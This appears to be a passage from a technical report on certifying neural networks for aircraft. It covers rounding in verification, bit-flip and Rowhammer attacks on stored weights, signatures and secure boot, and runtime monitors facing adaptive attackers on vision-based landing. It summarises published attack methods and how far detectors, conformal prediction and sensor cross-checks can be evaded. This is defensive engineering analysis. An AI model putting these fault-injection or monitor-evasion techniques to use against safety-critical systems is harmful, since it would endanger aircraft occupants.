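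Even if the checker is perfect, a certificate that assumes exact arithmetic does not guarantee the property on the aircraft's processor, where rounding can cause the network to violate it. An applicant would also need either a bound on the rounding error or a network that uses only integers.

### What one flipped bit can do

Even a correctly verified network can change after it is loaded. A computer stores each weight as a row of bits, and the effect of flipping a bit depends heavily on which bit it is.

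| Stored weight | Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (32-bit floating point) | Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| 0.5 (32-bit floating point) | Top exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 5 (8-bit integer) | Lowest bit | 4 |
| 5 (8-bit integer) | Sign bit | −123 |

A weight of 0.5 has a stored exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top bit makes it 254, or 11111110. The computer subtracts 127 from the stored exponent, so the weight jumps from 2⁻¹ to 2¹²⁷.

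The 8-bit format limits the damage because every weight must stay between −128 and 127. However, a simple check for very large weights would catch 1.7 × 10³⁸ but not −123, which is an ordinary 8-bit value.

### Attacks on stored weights

In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), Rakin and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the weights and can flip any stored bit. Flipping 13 of the 93 million bits in an image classifier cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 bits at random lowered it by less than one percentage point.

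Real attackers are more limited in which bits they can flip. The attack in *DeepHammer* (2020) uses Rowhammer, an effect in which very frequent access to one row of a memory chip makes cells in neighbouring rows lose their charge. Only some cells on a given chip will flip, and only in a particular direction, so the attacker has to find bits stored in those cells that would do harm if flipped that way.

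*GPUHammer* (2025) first demonstrated the effect on a separate graphics processor, an NVIDIA A6000. In the worst case, a single flipped bit reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. That attack caused about 16 flips per gigabyte of memory, while *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) caused about 114,000 per gigabyte on the same GPU model and 378,000 on another.

None of these experiments used avionics hardware, and the access they require is harder to get on an aircraft. The Rowhammer attacker runs a program on the same computer as the target. Anyone can rent time on a shared cloud server, but an aircraft computer should run only approved software. Someone who could install a program there might find it easier to replace the network's file.

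The attacks would matter more if programs from several suppliers shared one graphics processor, because a weakly protected level D program might then be able to corrupt the weights of a level C network. The risk also depends on the type of memory. One ACAS Xu network takes up about 52 KB and could stay in the processor's on-chip memory, which is not open to Rowhammer because it does not store bits as leaking charge. An image network with 138 million weights needs more than 500 MB, so it would normally be stored in DRAM, which is vulnerable.

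### Random faults and chosen faults

Aircraft designers already expect some flipped bits, because cosmic radiation causes them at cruising altitude. They can estimate how often this happens and treat the affected bits as random. Rakin and colleagues' results show that this would be misleading for an attack, because the attacker chooses which bits to flip. Thirteen random flips in that classifier would have about a one in 10⁹⁴ chance of hitting the 13 bits chosen in the attack.

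Error-correcting memory also depends on bit flips being rare. On the graphics processors that Lin and colleagues tested, it appears to protect blocks of 16 bytes. It corrects one flipped bit in a block and detects two, but three can go undetected. A gigabyte has 67 million such blocks, so two random flips have a one in 67 million chance of landing in the same block.

An attacker can overcome error correction by causing enough bit flips. With error correction off, Lin and colleagues caused about 94,000 flips in a quarter of a gigabyte on the most vulnerable model. If the flips had landed at random, about 270 blocks would have had two flips. Lin and colleagues found 306 such blocks and two more with three flips, so an attacker hardly needs to target particular blocks.

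With error correction on, which NVIDIA had recommended as the main defence against Rowhammer, an A6000 under attack had an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each error stopped the processor until someone reset it. On an aircraft, the network would stop running, which is acceptable only if a backup can take over. Programs could also go on using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the error was detected. Lin and colleagues showed that an ordinary user could exploit this delay, or an undetected triple error, to take full control of the computer.

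### Hashes, signatures and duplicate processors

A checksum, a short number calculated from a file, has the same weakness. A good 32-bit checksum misses only about one random change in four billion, but an attacker who alters the file can work out a second change that restores the original checksum. A cryptographic hash is much stronger, because nobody knows a practical way to find a different file with the same hash.

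The aircraft can recompute the hash of the weights during flight. At 500 MB per second, this would take 0.1 milliseconds for an ACAS Xu network but 1.1 seconds for the network with 138 million weights. The controller could act on more than 30 camera images before the longer check finished. The check also has to read the copy of the weights in memory that the network uses. An attacker with full control of the computer could disable the check or replace the reference hash, so a separate processor should run it.

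A digital signature also shows who approved the file. The manufacturer signs the file with a secret key, and the aircraft checks it with the matching public key. Secure boot applies this check to everything the computer starts. A small program in permanent memory checks the next program's signature before running it, and each program then checks the next, up to the network. This is a strong defence against someone who swaps the file through a maintenance laptop without the secret key. It doesn't detect bits that flip after start-up or a backdoor planted before delivery, since a network with such a backdoor would still receive a valid signature.

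For a learned controller, the signature should cover the compiled code, mathematical libraries and settings as well as the weights, because any of these can change the order in which numbers are added, which can change the output. The aircraft should also reject older versions so that an attacker cannot reinstall a correctly signed network with a known weakness.

Designers can also run the network on two processors and compare the outputs. This catches most faults that affect only one processor, whether random or deliberate, but it can't detect an altered file that both have loaded. Using two different types of processor makes it harder for one attack to work on both, but they may round differently. The comparison then needs some tolerance, and an attacker could keep the error within it. Rounding differences could also make two healthy processors give different advisories when the scores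 are nearly equal. Integer arithmetic avoids both problems because the outputs should match exactly.

### Signatures that must last for decades

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, so the public does not know whether the weaknesses affect the signatures on aircraft software. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

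Aircraft manufacturers would struggle to move that quickly. An aircraft type can stay in service for decades, and its secure-boot program may hold a public key in read-only memory. If the signature scheme failed, an attacker could sign an altered network, and every aircraft with that key would accept it. Signed records of training data would also be weaker evidence, because someone could forge and backdate them.

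For new designs, a manufacturer could require both a conventional signature and a post-quantum one, so that a forger would have to break both. One of the NIST standards relies only on the security of hash functions, which makes it a cautious choice for a key that cannot be replaced. Being able to switch the aircraft to a new algorithm later would be better still, but the update mechanism would need protection that lasts just as long. Operators of older aircraft would have to depend more on controlling who can load software, although European inspectors have listed access control among the areas that need improvement.

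## Whether a monitor can catch an attacker who knows it

A correctly signed and unaltered network can still misread a runway that someone has tampered with. If nobody can prove that the network resists such inputs, a monitor could be used to detect them in flight so that the aircraft disregards the network's output. An out-of-distribution monitor flags inputs unlike the training data, and related monitors look for signs of network error. These monitors can help with fog or a failing camera. The dispute is over whether they can catch an adaptive attacker, who knows how the monitor works and designs the attack to evade it.

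### What the detectors measure

The simplest detectors use only the image. They compute a few properties, such as brightness and contrast, and flag any value outside the range seen in training. Small adversarial changes barely affect these properties.

Other detectors look inside the network, whose later layers reduce the image to a list of numbers called features. During development, engineers record the average features μ of the training images and a table Σ of how the features vary together. In flight, the monitor measures how far the new features z are from the average:

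d(z)² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

For a single feature with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, a value of 9 has a distance of 4 because it is four standard deviations from the average. A simpler method, box abstraction, stores the lowest and highest values of each feature over images that the network handled correctly, and flags any value outside that range. An attacker who has the weights can compute the same distances and boxes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls monitoring internal features a critical gap in vision-based landing, and acknowledges that fully explaining how a deep network reaches its decisions is out of reach.

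An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks that process the same image, and disagreement among them is a warning. But inputs designed to fool one network often fool others, so an attack could make them all wrong in the same way.

A monitor can also compare successive outputs. At 70 m/s, an aircraft moves 2.3 metres between images taken 30 times a second, so a position estimate that jumps by 40 metres from one image to the next must be wrong. This check catches flickering errors, but it may miss the steady error that a painted mark can cause by staying in view.

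### Monitors for a traffic-detection camera

EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of flight-control software, studied how such monitors would fit into a safety case. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, use the example of a camera system that finds nearby aircraft and warns the pilot. They propose three kinds of monitor:

- checks on operating conditions such as altitude, speed, location and time of day;
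- checks on brightness and contrast, including in separate parts of the image, because a distant aircraft may be hard to see in one dark corner;
- a more complex detector, which could use an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar image.

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 values, more than many standard statistical tests can handle, so the monitors reduce each image to a few numbers. Cima and colleagues point out that although abnormal numbers indicate an abnormal image, an abnormal image can also produce normal numbers. This limitation matters more with an attacker, who needs only one harmful image that the monitor scores as normal.

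Their hazard analysis shows how valuable a reliable monitor would be. A system failure is minor if the crew is warned, but hazardous if there is no warning while another aircraft is on a collision course. The FAA's scheme for large aeroplanes sets the maximum allowed probability of a minor failure 10,000 times higher than that of a hazardous one.

Even so, Cima and colleagues argue that a monitor cannot replace assurance of the network. Recognising a dangerous situation may be as complex as the network's own task, and if so, engineers would do better to improve the network. Even a perfect monitor would only report the network's failures, and the network could still fail often. They recommend a high assurance level for the network, the tracking software and the out-of-distribution monitor together. Their argument challenges the case for runtime assurance, but the published report gives no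 measured detection rates for the monitors it proposes.

### Results on runway images

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* reports tests of three monitors for a network that draws a box around the runway. The tests used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were absent from the training data. The first monitor checked whether the aircraft was within the normal approach cone, the second checked four image properties, including brightness and the number of edges, and the third applied box abstraction to the network's features. The table shows the results, recalculated as percentages.

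| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of errors caught | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Approach cone | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Features | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

A monitor that rejected 41% of images at random would catch about 41% of the errors, so the three monitors together do only slightly better than chance. The feature monitor is about twice as good as chance. The other two check for unfamiliar conditions instead of errors, and the network's output is often correct in those conditions. Together the monitors wrongly reject 31% of all images, and the researchers consider the resulting availability too low for safety-critical systems.

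They also tested images altered with blur, fog, noise and brightness changes. The image-property monitor rejected nearly every noisy image, including those the network had handled correctly. Under the heaviest noise, the feature monitor caught only 6% of the errors. The tests did not include attacks. The researchers classify adversarial inputs as errors on familiar-looking images, so monitors of the network's features or outputs would have to catch them.

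### A hundred false alarms an hour

A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would be a great improvement on these results. But at 30 images a second, or 108,000 an hour, it would still raise 108 false alarms an hour.

The usual way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several flagged images in a row. If each image has probability p of being falsely flagged, independently of the others, a run of k false flags occurs about 108,000 × pᵏ times an hour. With p = 0.001, requiring two in a row cuts the rate to about one false alarm in nine hours, and requiring three cuts it to about one in 9,300 hours.

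But successive images look almost the same, so their errors are rarely independent. Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated errors, which a slight change in the image may remove, from errors in conditions with little training data, which tend to persist. If the monitor has a 90% chance of flagging the next image after each false alarm, the 108 flagged images an hour come in about 11 groups, averaging ten images each.

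| Flagged images required in a row | False alarms per hour, independent | False alarms per hour, persistent | Added delay | Distance flown at 70 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 10.8 | 0 s | 0 m |
| 2 | 0.11 | 9.7 | 0.03 s | 2 m |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 8.7 | 0.07 s | 5 m |
| 46 | Practically none | 0.09 | 1.5 s | 105 m |

When errors persist, the monitor must wait 1.5 seconds before raising an alarm to keep false alarms to about one in 11 hours. An attack that does its harm within those 1.5 seconds would succeed before the alarm. Requiring a long run of flags also makes real attacks easy to miss. If the monitor flags 90% of attacked images, each independently, the chance that it flags 46 in a row is only 0.8%. Counting the flags among the last 46 images would detect attacks better but raise more false alarms.

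Even at that reduced rate, if an attack occurred once in a million flight hours, crews would see more than 90,000 false alarms for each real one. The response to an alarm therefore has to be one the aircraft can repeat often without much disruption, such as using another navigation source, rather than abandoning the landing.

### Why strong detection implies strong robustness

Detection appeals to engineers because noticing an attack seems easier than giving the right answer in spite of it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the two tasks are closely related. Call a detector robust at distance ε for an image x if it accepts x and classifies it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust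 at distance ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the possibly altered image x̂. If it accepts the image, return its answer.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of x̂ for an image that the detector accepts, and return the answer for that one.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. The search must succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of the altered image and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the detector correctly classifies every image it accepts within that distance of x. The classifier's answer is therefore correct.

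Error-correcting codes work similarly. If a sender transmits only 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one.

The search in step 2 would take far too long for a large network, so the theorem does not rule out a useful detector. But it can help check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. Tramèr argues that a lack of data now seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power does, so an extremely robust classifier would be surprising even if it were slow.

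One published detector was claimed to be at least 75% accurate under attack on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, for changes of up to 2.9 in Euclidean distance. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy for changes of up to 1.45, half that distance, where the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 30%. Of the 14 detectors he examined, 12 implied a similar breakthrough in classification that their designers had not claimed. Many published detectors have since failed against adaptive attackers.

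An aviation authority could apply the same test to an applicant's claims. A claim that a detector achieves 90% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 16/255 of the brightness range would imply a classifier that achieves 90% at 8/255, where the record mentioned earlier is about 74%. The authority would have good reason to ask for tests with stronger attacks before believing the claim.

The theorem is about classes, but its proof also works for a position estimate if "correct" means "within the permitted error". The proof does not cover stickers, because it requires a measure of distance in which two changes made together are no larger than the sum of their sizes. The usual measure of a patch, the number of adjacent pixels it changes, lacks this property. The theorem therefore does not rule out that detecting a sticker is much easier than resisting one.

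### Why conformal guarantees lapse

Conformal prediction seems to offer a guarantee that holds for any network, which the other detectors lack. It replaces a single answer with a set or range of answers that contains the truth with a chosen probability. A monitor can raise an alarm when the set or range is too large to be useful.

Suppose engineers measure a network's position error on 999 calibration images that it did not see in training, and the 900th smallest error is 4 metres. In flight, the system reports each position estimate as plus or minus 4 metres. If a new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest, which means it is no more than 4 metres.

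This argument assumes that the images are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. As with the generalisation bounds, an attacker who chooses the inputs breaks this assumption, because an image chosen for its large error could rank last every time.

Even without an attacker, the guarantee holds only on average over all images, so the errors could all occur at one airport. With n calibration images, the smallest risk it can support is 1/(n + 1), so a risk of one in 10 million per image would require almost 10 million calibration images.

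Researchers have tried to restore the guarantee by enlarging the sets to allow for the worst change within a stated distance. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses networks whose outputs can change only by a limited amount when the input changes. The target was 90% coverage on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with changes of up to 0.02 in Euclidean distance. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of that size is equivalent to altering one colour value in one pixel by five grey levels. The sets contained 111 classes on average, compared with all 1,000 for a competing method, but 111 is still a lot to accept for protection against such a small change.

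Engineers can also calibrate on images they have attacked themselves. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, find that this can keep coverage near its target over a range of attack strengths. Engineers still have to choose which strength to prepare for. Poisoned data is a further problem, according to *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025). False calibration examples could, for instance, make a predicted range too narrow.

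### Checking the corners against the runway's shape

A monitor can also use facts that do not come from training data. Satellite navigation receivers already check whether their signals are consistent with one another. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts this check to a network that locates the four corners of a runway.

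The four runway corners give eight image coordinates, but the aircraft's position and orientation are only six unknowns, so the two extra measurements make a check possible. The software finds the position and orientation that best fit the detected corners, calculates where the corners of a runway with the known dimensions should then appear, and compares these with the detected corners. It rejects the result if the mismatch is large relative to the network's predicted uncertainty.

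In tests on landing images, Valentin and colleagues simulated a mistake that placed the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true position. The resulting mismatches were clearly separate from normal ones. The networks processed 30 to 60 images a second on an ordinary laptop, fast enough for use in flight. But Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check weakens as the corner errors become more correlated and cannot detect perfectly correlated errors.

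*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large an undetected error could be. Without assumptions about the fault, the error has no limit, because four false runway corners can fit a different position perfectly and leave no mismatch to detect. To get a finite limit, the paper assumes that at most one of the four corners is faulty and that each has an independent one in 10,000 chance of a fault. Two particular corners would then fail together once in 100 million images. This probability does not apply to an attacker who can make the network mistake something else for the runway, because that may shift all four corners at once.

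Another sensor can rule out some of these false solutions. If all four corners move sideways by the same amount in the image, their positions are consistent with the aircraft pointing in a slightly different direction. An inertial sensor, which measures the aircraft's rotation and acceleration, can show that the aircraft has not turned. In simulations at 2 kilometres from the runway, with a risk budget of 10⁻⁵, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues found that supplying the true orientation cut the error limit along the approach from more than 700 metres to less than 140. The sideways and vertical limits fell from between 24 and 52 metres to about 2.5 and 6 metres. These figures still assume a single faulty corner, and neither study tested an attack.

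### What independent sensors require of an attacker

The best reply to the adaptive attacker is to compare the camera's position estimate with sensors that work on different physical principles. The attacker may know exactly how the comparison works but must still falsify several measurements in the real world. For each source, this requires a different kind of access:

| Source | What the attacker would have to do |
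|---|---|
| Camera | Change the scene or the camera's data |
| Satellite navigation | Transmit false signals, or gain access to the receiver |
| Inertial sensors | Usually, gain access to the aircraft |
| Radio altimeter with a terrain map | Falsify the measured height or alter the stored map |

The false values would also have to agree with each other and with the aircraft's movement throughout the approach. This is much harder than finding one image that passes a detector.

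Cima and colleagues describe a taxiing system with a monitor of this kind. The monitor stops the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show that it is too far from its intended path, or if the output of a conventional vision program differs significantly from the network's. An autoencoder also checks for unfamiliar images, but the designers did not trust it to enforce safety. The satellite and inertial check protects best against a false painted line, because the conventional vision program may follow the same line as the network.

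The other sensors can also lose their independence from one another. Many navigation systems use satellite positions to correct the inertial ones, so a false satellite signal could gradually affect both. An applicant would need to show that at least one source remains uncorrected by the others long enough to expose the attack.

The accuracy of the comparison limits what it can catch. Suppose the sideways error has a standard deviation of 1 metre for the camera and 3 metres for the independent source. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2 metres. A threshold of 10.4 metres gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per image, or 108 an hour. Reducing that to one false alarm in 9,300 hours without waiting for more images requires a threshold of about 19 metres. An attacker could then shift the camera's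 estimate by 15 metres with about a one in ten chance of an alarm on any given image. On a runway 50 metres wide, that would leave the aircraft's centre 10 metres from the edge.

The independent source may also be missing when it is needed, since one reason to develop camera-based landing is to provide guidance when satellite navigation is unavailable or unreliable. Inertial sensors can replace satellite navigation only briefly, because their errors accumulate. With no other errors, a constant acceleration error of 0.001 m/s² makes the position wrong by 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. Inertial sensors could therefore check the last minute of an approach if the aircraft knew its true position and speed when that minute began.
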